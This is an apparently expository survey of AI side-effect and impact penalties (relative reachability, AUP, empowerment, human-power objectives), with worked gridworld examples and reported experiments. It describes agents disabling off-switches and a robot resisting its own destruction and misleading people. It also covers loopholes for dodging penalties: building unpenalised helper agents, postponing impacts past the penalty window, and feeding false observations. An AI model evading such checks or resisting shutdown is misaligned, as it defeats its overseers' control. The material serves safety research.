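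The designer doesn't need to choose auxiliary rewards as informative as these. Turner and his co-authors mostly drew them at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. The vase world suggests why this can work. In the long run, the value of a random reward depends mostly on the best state that the robot can reach and stay in. The best of the eight states has an even chance of being one with an intact vase, which the robot can no longer reach if it rushes and breaks the vase. With five independent random rewards, the chance that rushing puts none of their best states out of reach is only 1 in 32.

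AUP also takes less computation than relative reachability, which in its exact form requires a value for every pair of states. The vase world has 64 such pairs, but a world with a billion states has a billion billion. AUP requires one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

### Results in gridworlds

In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the shortest route wedges the box in a corner. Pushing the box right instead leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side and can't restore the starting position exactly. Both pushes are irreversible, so unreachability gives them the same maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with each combination of measure and baseline, averaging the results over 20 runs. With every baseline, the unreachability agent wedged the box in the corner. The agents with the newer measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, pushed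 it right.

The 2020 experiments added harder puzzles in which the agent collects two or three coins with as many boxes in the way. A coin disappears when the agent takes it, so the task requires irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues measured the average interference per episode in the sushi restaurant and the average number of side effects per episode in the other worlds.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
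|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Only the exact method with a baseline avoided every fault, and it ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle. The neural network that estimated the values instead handled all five worlds, but in the largest it let through about a third of the side effects.

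The AUP experiments compared seven agents in five worlds. Besides the conveyor-belt vase and the pallet, the worlds contained a crate that the agent could wedge in a corner, a person it could bump into and an off-switch it could disable. An ordinary learning agent failed the last three. Only AUP with rollouts passed all five, while relative reachability failed on the off-switch and the conveyor belt. However, the relative reachability agent used an inaction baseline and ignored gains. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses, so the results don't show that auxiliary rewards are better than counting states. AUP used 30 random auxiliary rewards by default, although five were enough in the crate world.

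### SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five worlds, each with only dozens of states and one possible side effect. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley presented a much larger test environment for measuring progress. They thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to worlds of this size.

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves about the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a delicate pattern just by walking up to it. The levels are randomly generated and have billions of possible states. The agent is rewarded for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones, and green cells don't affect the reward. The side effect score, which the agent never receives, measures how much the final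 positions of the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary reward. Completely random rewards would have taken far too long to learn in such a large world, so the researchers first let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty.

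The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty. Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Most results come from several runs on each of four sets of eight levels.

| Task | AUP's reward against PPO | AUP's side effects against PPO | Agent with the simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells, easy | Higher | 27.8% | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
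| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Make grey cells, more green cells present | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Make grey cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

The simple penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because only the agent changes anything there, so the number of altered cells is close to the hidden score. The fourth task is a better test of a general method, and there AUP more than halved the side effects while earning slightly more reward than PPO. Wainwright and Eckersley had suspected that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of perfect agents but need not be true of agents that are still learning, since the penalty might happen to guide them towards the task.

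There are reasons for caution about these results. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. When they used more levels in the easy task, side effects tended to rise, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO at every setting tested. AUP's performance also varied with the levels it happened to get. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, the reverse of the gridworld result. Turner and colleagues don't establish why, but they suggest that the value of a state may be strongly correlated across reward functions, so that one reward function can represent many.

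Later researchers built on this idea. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, but trained a separate safety agent on the side effect signal. Turner later defined power formally, as POWER, and included his work on AUP in a thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted $\lambda$ while the system ran.

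### Penalising gains as well as losses

AUP penalises the agent for becoming more able to pursue an auxiliary goal because the designers need to be able to correct the agent as well as prevent damage. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the off-switch raises almost all of its attainable values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this.

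The experiments partly support the argument. Turner and colleagues found that an AUP agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues found the same for both relative reachability and attainable utility with the inaction baseline, and in both cases penalising gains solved the problem. But this solution depends on how the designer models shutdown. It works when switching the agent off ends the episode, but not in another gridworld where the interrupted agent gets stuck.

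Krakovna and colleagues warned that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses would. In the vase world, a one-sided AUP penalty, which counts only losses, is 4.5 for the rush and 0 for every step of the walk. The robot therefore walks whenever $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2, and no value is high enough to make it give up. The two-sided penalty has an upper limit of 20 only because it also counts the robot's increased ability to be at position 4, which is where the designer wanted it to go. Penalising losses protects the surroundings, while penalising gains keeps the agent under control, and one value of $\lambda$ may not suit both.

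### Choosing the states and the goals

None of these measures depends directly on what people value, so the penalty depends on which states or goals the designer includes. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight. In the discounted vase world, more than half of the small penalty for stepping right arises because breaking the vase would now take one step longer. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback. This would help, but the penalty would then depend on information about human preferences.

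AUP can fail completely with the wrong auxiliary goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to be at position 4, which has the same reward as the task. Rushing is then worth $9 - 0.9\lambda$ and walking $8.1 - 0.81\lambda$, which is always nine tenths as much. The robot rushes at any $\lambda$ below 10 and stays put at any higher value, so it never walks round the vase. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner suggested that an advanced agent's own goal might be the only auxiliary goal it needs, because power is what matters and it is useful for every goal. The vase world is a counterexample for side effects that have nothing to do with power.

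Turner's other answer was to draw goals at random or to choose some loosely related to the setting, such as cleaning and stacking pallets for a robot in a factory. The gridworld and SafeLife results are good evidence that random goals work when the agent handles nearby objects it may need again, but weaker evidence that they work for more distant effects. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may have distant effects that don't change its auxiliary values. For example, a factory might poison a river downstream and still be just as able to make widgets, clean its floor and stack its pallets.

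### Learning the penalty by acting first

An agent can compute these penalties only if it knows what each action makes possible or impossible. In most of the experiments, it learned this by trial and error. In the 2018 work on relative reachability, the agent based its estimates on the moves it had made. The model-free AUP agent explored at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 training episodes, and training in SafeLife ran for more than a million steps before the penalty applied. If the robot in the vase world has no model of the vase, it has to break the vase to learn that the loss is permanent.

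AUP is meant to improve the behaviour an agent ends up with, so Turner and colleagues accepted that the agent can still make damaging mistakes during training. They thought designers could combine AUP with methods for safe exploration. An accurate simulator, where one exists, would also solve the problem. The 2019 paper also suggests that designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and keep the Q-functions it learned. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, it will already have penalties for harming vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment. This protection covers only the kinds of object it met in training.

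### Agents that build helpers

Stuart Armstrong raised a more basic objection. These penalties depend on what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent might avoid them by building a helper agent that the formula does not cover. The helper then pursues the task without penalty. If having a helper would make the first agent more capable, the helper can restrict the first agent just enough to cancel the increase.

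A small addition to the vase world shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot at position 2 can spend one step building a helper beside it. At the next step the helper rushes to position 4 and breaks the vase, unless the robot signals it to stop. The task reward and the second auxiliary reward are both given when either machine is at position 4. Building the helper changes neither auxiliary value, because the robot could still save the vase by sending the signal and could not get a machine to position 4 any sooner. After building the helper, the robot does nothing, which never has a penalty. This plan is worth 8.1 for any $\lambda$, while walking is worth $8.1 - 0.405\lambda$. The robot rushes if $\lambda$ is below about 0.18 and builds the helper if it is higher, so the vase breaks whatever the value of $\lambda$.

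An inaction rollout would detect this helper, since the vase breaks while the simulated robot stands idle. Another helper could avoid detection by waiting until the rollout ends, though the delay would reduce the task reward somewhat. Turner's original post lists several similar tricks, including postponing an impact until after the period the penalty covers. Another is a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and shows it false observations, so that its attainable values appear unchanged.

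*Towards a New Impact Measure* proposes guarding against such tricks with an extra check that penalises any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. The robot's helper would fail this check because it brings position 4 no closer, but a faster helper would pass because it advances the task. Adding the task reward to the auxiliary goals discourages fast helpers but not slow ones. A designer could use both remedies, but each covers a known trick, and there may be others.

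### What Nayebi proves

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of AUP in its design for a corrigible agent, which is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five separate objectives: to wait for human approval, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task. Their weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$ differ by enough that no gain in the task can make up for a failure in any of the first four.

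The impact objective is meant for an agent that isn't sure what state the world is in. Let $b$ be its present beliefs about the state, as a set of probabilities, and $b'$ its beliefs after acting. With $k$ auxiliary functions $u^{(i)}$, each between 0 and 1, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left| \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] \right|$$

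Apart from using beliefs, Nayebi's approach differs from AUP in that it compares the expected value of a function of the state, rather than the best that the agent could achieve from now on. It therefore measures lost options only if the designer picks functions that describe options, such as whether the off-switch still works.

The first main theorem covers a game with a single round. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy is to wait for approval, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and keep the impact penalty at zero, and only then to pursue the task. The proofs don't assume any particular auxiliary functions, so they show that the agent will minimise the penalty it is given, but not that breaking a vase would increase that penalty.

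Another theorem extends the result to several rounds and to imperfectly learned objectives. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent will act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step. As stated, its assumptions are very restrictive. A safety margin, which is at most $\alpha_4$, must exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a total that includes the first four weights. Those weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$, so $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ must be below 1 and the discount factor below 1/9. Such an agent gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step, whereas the AUP experiments used discount factors of 0.97 and 0.996. The bound also contains a factor that grows at least ninefold with each extra round and exceeds 7,000 after five, so the bound is useful only if the learning errors are tiny.

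Nayebi stipulates that every agent the first agent creates inherits the same five objectives, so the theorem excludes the kind of helper that Armstrong described. Nayebi also proves that, if an attacker has altered an agent's objectives, no procedure can decide in every case whether the agent will ever break the rules. It is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

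## Empowerment as a measure of an agent's influence

Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its surroundings as a single number, without referring to goals. By contrast, relative reachability compares states one by one, and AUP needs a set of auxiliary goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), its purpose was to give an agent a motive of its own, from which more complex behaviour could develop. An agent that maximises empowerment may avoid walls and pick up keys without any other reward. Safety researchers have proposed using the measure in two opposite ways, by penalising the agent's own empowerment and by protecting or raising that of the people around it.

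### From actions to observations

Klyubin and his co-authors treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing actions and receives one through its sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that can pass from the actions to the later observation.

Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at random and a lamp then lights up red or green. Someone who doesn't know which button it pressed has two equally likely colours to choose between, which is an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit. If the lamp always follows the button, knowing the button removes the whole bit. If the lamp follows it nine times out of ten, knowing the button removes 0.53 bits. If the colour has nothing to do with the button, it removes none. This reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between action and result:

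$$I(A; O) = H(O) - H(O \mid A)$$

Here $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the observation, and $H(O \mid A)$ is what remains once the action is known. Mutual information also depends on how often the agent chooses each action. A robot that always presses the same button conveys nothing, even if the lamp is perfectly obedient. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing. The $n$-step empowerment of an agent in state $s_t$ is therefore

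$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t, \dots, a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1};\ O_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

The distribution $p$ is used only in the calculation. As the same three researchers point out in their earlier introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), the agent calculates how it could affect the world but doesn't have to take any of those actions. For example, an agent with the key to a door is more empowered than one without it, even if it never opens the door.

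The original definition uses the agent's own sensors, so influence that the agent can't observe adds nothing, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's location. This is a serious gap in a measure of side effects, because an agent could do any amount of damage it can't observe without increasing the measure. Most of the safety research, like the calculations below, uses the future state of the world instead.

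In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so $H(O \mid A)$ is 0 and empowerment is the largest $H(O)$ the agent can produce. $H(O)$ is largest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by picking one action sequence for each outcome and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. With $N$ possible outcomes, empowerment is then $\log_2 N$ bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the same value for perfect control over $N$ distinguishable states, and 0 bits for an agent whose actions have no effect.

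In the eight-state vase world, six steps are just enough for the robot to reach any state if the vase starts intact. The longest journey starts at position 4. The robot needs two steps to get back to position 2, one to rush past the vase and break it, and three to walk from position 4 to position 1. Since it can reach all eight states, its empowerment is 3 bits. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only four states, so its empowerment falls to 2 bits.

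### Penalising the agent's own empowerment

Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers might want to keep an agent out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects. For example, they would not want a cleaning robot to take a full bucket into a computer room, where a spill could ruin the equipment, even if it had no plans to wash anything there. Penalizing empowerment might discourage this, because the bucket gives the robot more ways to change the room. Empowerment would have to be measured over fairly few steps, though, because over a long horizon a robot that could fetch the bucket already has most of that influence.

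They also explained why the idea would not work as written. One objection is that an agent may destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The eight-state world shows this incentive. Suppose the robot loses $\lambda$ of reward per bit of empowerment at every step. From position 2, excluding the current step's penalty, rushing is worth $9 - 18\lambda$ and walking is worth $8.1 - 27\lambda$. The penalty raises the advantage of rushing from 0.9 to $0.9 + 9\lambda$, so a stronger penalty gives the robot more reason to break the vase. Even a robot with no task would break it, because that would reduce its penalty from $3\lambda$ to $2\lambda$ per step.

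The designer can solve this problem by penalizing any change in empowerment, up or down, relative to a no-op baseline, as AUP does for its auxiliary goals. Rushing changes empowerment by 1 bit and is worth $9 - \lambda$, while walking leaves empowerment unchanged and is worth 8.1. The robot then walks whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.9, and no value of $\lambda$ makes it abandon the task. Penalizing only gains in empowerment would remove the robot's reason to break the vase but give it no reason to avoid breaking it.

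Amodei and colleagues also objected that empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment more than how much the agent affects it. If an agent can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, its empowerment is at most 1 bit, the same as if it could only choose whether to break a vase. Comparing empowerment with a baseline doesn't solve this problem. A better variant would have to weight outcomes by how much they differ, so someone would have to decide which differences are large. That would require some of the information about human preferences that empowerment's inventors had managed without.

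The converse problem arises when a bystander writes down everything the agent does. From position 1 in the vase world, the robot has 379 possible sequences of six moves, counting staying put as a move. These sequences lead to only eight states, but with the bystander present they also produce 379 different pages of notes. Empowerment rises from 3 bits to 8.6, although the robot can do nothing new of any importance. The same 379 sequences are available after the vase breaks, so breaking it no longer changes empowerment at position 1, which stays at 8.6 bits.

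Designers could deal with the notes by restricting the outcome to chosen variables, such as the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The original definition partly does this, since it excludes notes the agent can't see. But choosing the variables is the same difficulty that Armstrong and Levinstein faced with their billions of questions, and the penalty would miss damage to anything left out. Of the three objections, a baseline answers the one about destroying options, and a good choice of variables answers the one about the note-taker. The objection about the electricity is the hardest to meet without judging what matters.

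### Comparison with reachability and attainable utility

In a deterministic world without discounting, empowerment and relative reachability both depend on which states the agent can still reach. They treat repeated damage differently because empowerment is the logarithm of the number of those states. Suppose the robot's room contains ten vases that it can break independently, and the horizon is long enough to break them all. Its empowerment starts at 12 bits and falls by 1 bit with each vase it breaks, whereas relative reachability adds almost no penalty for the tenth. A penalty on changes in empowerment would therefore be as large for the last vase as for the first.

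Relative reachability has the advantage of checking each state separately, so a new option can't make up for a lost one. Empowerment depends on the total number of outcomes, so one option can replace another without changing the measure.

| | Relative reachability | AUP | Change in empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Each state that has become harder to reach | Changes in the best attainable value for each auxiliary goal | The number of outcomes the agent can select, on a logarithmic scale |
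| What it leaves out | How much each state matters | Effects that alter no auxiliary goal | Which outcomes they are and how much they differ |
| Penalty for rushing past one vase | 0.5 | 4.95 with the two goals used earlier | 1 bit |

Of the three measures, only AUP could distinguish the electricity supply from a vase, and only if the designer includes a goal for which the electricity matters. All three describe what the agent itself can do. A robot's options are at best a rough guide to what a person loses when the robot breaks something, which is a reason to measure the person's options directly.

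### Raising the person's empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added the empowerment of a person to the reward of an assistant:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\, \mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The coefficient $c$ sets how much the person's empowerment matters. An assistant with this reward has no reason to destroy options just to destroy them, and it loses reward if it breaks something the person could have used. Du and colleagues wanted the assistant to help people without having to guess their goals. In one of their illustrations, a robot controls four doors. It opens two and leaves the others shut, because one is too small for the person and the other leads somewhere the person can already go.

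The empowerment reward was tested in a gridworld where four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. For comparison, another robot inferred the goal from the person's movements. When this robot had two candidate goals and one was correct, the person always reached the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was not among the candidates, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The robot sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then stood next to it and gave no further clues. With the empowerment reward, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials but took 4.8 steps on average.

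Exact empowerment was too slow to compute for an experiment with people, so Du and colleagues replaced it with a proxy. They simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the end positions varied. Twenty participants then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with the help of an artificial copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included the proxy, and in 17% when it didn't. Unlike channel capacity, the proxy grows with the distance between outcomes. This matters for the electricity example because it makes the proxy more sensitive to the size of an effect.

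The weight on empowerment had to be very small, at 0.001. When it was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The player wanted to land, but a craft on the ground can no longer reach many places, so the copilot preserved the player's options by preventing the landing.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, looked for a method that would work in larger environments. They dropped the maximum from the definition and measured the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later:

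$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\ s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Effective empowerment measures how much information the person's action $a_t^H$ gives about $s^+$, a state some random number of steps ahead, when the human and the robot follow policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$. It can be estimated with two neural networks, one trained to predict the future state from the person's action and the other to predict it without that information. The robot's reward is the difference between the two predictions, so it is larger when the person's action makes a larger difference.

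In the test, the assistant played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program trained to imitate human players in place of the person. The scores are the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
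| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one recorded case, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This delays the dish but gives the cook's choice more influence.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and reward. For a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward that the person obtains, so high empowerment guarantees some average reward. The proof assumes that the person can eventually reach every state. The average is over goals spread evenly across all states, so the result doesn't guarantee reward for any particular person's goal. They gave the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer holidays to choose from, but it would not want an assistant to obstruct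 the decision.

Dropping the maximum is a drawback for measuring side effects, because effective empowerment depends on how people currently behave, and an option they never take adds nothing to it. An assistant could brick up a fire exit that nobody has ever used without lowering the effective empowerment of anyone in the building. Empowerment as originally defined would fall, provided the exit leads somewhere the other doors don't. The group has continued this work, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) cites a later paper of theirs on training language-model agents to empower people.

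### Control over things nobody wants

Even the full version of human empowerment can favour useless choices. If a robot breaks its owner's vase and installs a lamp with a switch, the owner may have as many options as before. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The robot must choose between an arrangement in which the person can reach any goal but a board of seven switches is frozen, and one in which the switches work but every goal is blocked.

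They count whole sequences of events instead of final states. With the goals open, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possibilities and 3.7 bits. With the switches working, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven or leave them alone), which makes $8^3 = 512$ possibilities and 9 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will choose working switches and leave the person unable to reach any of the goals. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

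Mutual information also can't detect swapped controls. Suppose a person has two possible goals and an interface that achieves the intended one 90% of the time. If the robot rewires it so that each command has the effect of the other, and the person keeps using it as before, the person never succeeds. The mutual information between goal and outcome is 0.9 bits before and after the rewiring, because the outcome reveals the goal equally well.

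These examples are contrived, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was rewired. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement. Empowerment is a reasonable indicator under these conditions, but an assistant that maximised it would often choose the wrong state.

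Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed to measure goals directly. For each goal $g$ that person $h$ might have, they define $C_h^g(s)$ as the discounted probability that the person would attain it from state $s$ if they tried. They describe it as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, applied to the person instead of the agent. The person's individual power is

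$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The parameter $\zeta$ must be greater than 1, and the suggested value is 2. Someone who can choose with certainty between $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of individual power, which equals their empowerment. The two measures differ when results are uncertain. Suppose a person can choose between two coin tosses, one that gives outcome A or B and another that gives C or D. The choice of toss carries 1 bit of information about the outcome, so empowerment is 1 bit. The person can get each outcome with a probability of at most one half, so with $\zeta = 2$ individual power is $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$. Zero seems the better answer, since the person can't reliably get any of the four outcomes.

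The formula also accounts for human error. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible, even if having more options led the user to make more mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their assistant would stop at about $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the user picks the best one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about six. Similarly, if the user gives the wrong command 10% of the time, their assistant will ask for confirmation before it acts irreversibly.

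*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tests an earlier version of the measure in a small gridworld, where a locked door stands between a person and an unknown goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It didn't infer the goal, but the researchers had specified every open square as a possible goal. The choice of goals is as important here as the choice of auxiliary rewards is in AUP, because if none of the goals requires the vase, breaking it doesn't reduce anyone's power by this measure.

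### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that raises its user's empowerment may lower someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in random layouts on a five-by-five grid, with boxes only the assistant could move. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander had less effective empowerment with an assistant trained to help the user than with one that acted at random.

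| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push the boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull the boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often. They explain the 96% figure by suggesting that an assistant that infers goals may treat the bystander as a disturbance and freeze it, whereas their empowerment calculation already assumes the bystander moves at random.

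The choice of baseline affects these figures. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. The experiment compares the trained assistant with a random one, which sometimes moves the box by accident, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment. Compared with an assistant that does nothing, the trained assistant did not disempower the bystander. Other cases are harmful under any baseline, such as when an assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

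Reachability can miss this kind of loss because, as Yang and colleagues note, a state may remain accessible while other agents control whether anyone gets there. If an assistant wheels a patient from room to room on a fixed schedule, the patient still reaches every room, but their own actions no longer determine which room they are in.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less. They weighted the two people equally and acknowledged that the method provides no way to tell whether equal weighting is right.

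Heitzig and Potham do take a position on how to weigh people. They combine individual power into a total that gives most weight to whoever has least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With $\xi = 1$ and two people who have 1 bit each, $P$ is 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice between two goals, $P$ falls below 0 and stays there however much power the other person gains. With $\xi = 2$, the same protection holds when up to three other people gain power. A plain sum of empowerment would allow the robot to take away all of one person's choices if another person gained enough.

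This objective has side effects of its own. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to usually let people pause it but to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. The robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals overall. The gridworld with the locked door contained only one person, so it did not test the rule for sharing power.

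## Why a definition is said to be needed before a penalty

Every penalty described so far fails in some case, and most researchers have responded by repairing one formula at a time. Others argue that these repairs have no clear target, because researchers haven't agreed on what the formulas should measure. Their argument has four premises:

1. Designers choose the parts of each penalty by intuition and test the result in a few small worlds.
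2. Different penalties give different results for the same case, and nothing in the formulas settles which result is right.
3. Without an independent definition of a side effect, nobody can prove that a method is safe, tell whether it has worked or carry it over to a new setting.
4. Researchers can state such a definition without first writing down everything that people value.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument.

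### Choices that small tests don't settle

Turner and colleagues found no consensus on what problem the penalties solve. They called the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science", and said the same about how a penalty treats gains and losses in what the agent can achieve. A designer can count only losses, count both, or let gains and losses cancel out. Combining these three options with the three baselines discussed earlier gives nine possible penalties for each choice of goals and $\lambda$.

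In an extra experiment in the same paper, Turner and colleagues removed the absolute value from the AUP formula, so that losses cancelled gains. The altered agent followed the same policies as the ordinary AUP agent in both of their gridworlds, one with a crate and one with a person pacing back and forth. This small test therefore gave no reason to prefer either version.

The two versions produce opposite behaviour in the eight-state vase world. With the two auxiliary goals used earlier, rushing past the vase lowers one attainable value by 9 and raises the other by 0.9, an average change of $-4.05$. Subtracting a negative penalty adds to the reward, so rushing is worth $9 + 4.05\lambda$ and walking is worth $8.1 - 0.405\lambda$. The robot therefore breaks the vase at any value of $\lambda$, whereas under the ordinary formula it walks round the vase when $\lambda$ is between about 0.2 and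 20.

Toy worlds are useful for finding faults in penalty formulas, as Krakovna argued. But a formula that passes a test in a toy world has only matched people's intuitions about that one layout, and a rival formula may have matched them too.

The first premise still holds, but less strongly than in 2018, because researchers now have SafeLife and a derivation for the future-task reward. However, somebody has to choose the future tasks, and the SafeLife results for AUP come from the levels used in training.

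### Mending a vase

Suppose the vase is already broken when the robot reaches position 2, and a tube of glue there will dry out unless the robot uses it at once. Nobody has asked the robot to mend the vase. Mending it takes one step and leaves the robot where it is. The table compares the penalty for mending a broken vase with the penalty for breaking an intact one. Both penalties use doing nothing for one step as the baseline.

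| Measure | Breaking the vase | Mending the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0.5 | 0 |
| AUP, losses only | 4.5 | 0 |
| AUP, gains and losses | 4.95 | 4.5 |
| Change in empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Two of the measures give no penalty for mending the vase. The ordinary AUP penalty is almost as large for mending as for breaking, and the last measure penalises both equally. Most owners would be pleased to have the vase mended, but an owner waiting for an insurance assessor to see the damage would not. Researchers designed the formulas to work without information about what the owner wants, so the formulas can't be used to decide which penalty is right.

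Turner used a more extreme example to argue for AUP over relative reachability. In it, one action rotates a distant shell of stars that nobody can ever reach, and another ruins the Earth, except for what one person needs to survive. The rotation makes every previously reachable state unreachable, because each of those states included the old positions of the stars. Relative reachability therefore gives the rotation the maximum penalty, although it hardly affects what anyone can do. Turner concluded that ruining the Earth has the larger impact. That seems right, but he reached that conclusion by asking what matters to people, not by examining the formulas.

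Schimpf and Fluri describe a case in which the future-task penalty fails. This penalty rewards the agent only for tasks that an imaginary reference agent could also complete. Suppose a second, hostile AI would have destroyed the Earth if the real agent had not stopped it. The reference agent can then complete no tasks, so the extra reward is zero whatever the real agent does, and the penalty no longer restrains it. Similarly, if a robot puts out a fire that would have burned the house down, this penalty gives it no reason to spare the vases inside, whereas a stepwise penalty would still give it one.

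A defender of the penalties could reply that they serve different purposes. AUP counts gains to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch, so a designer who cares only about breakages can leave gains out. That is a reasonable way to choose, but it relies on a purpose the designer has stated separately from any formula. The second premise holds because it is only that the choice relies on such a purpose.

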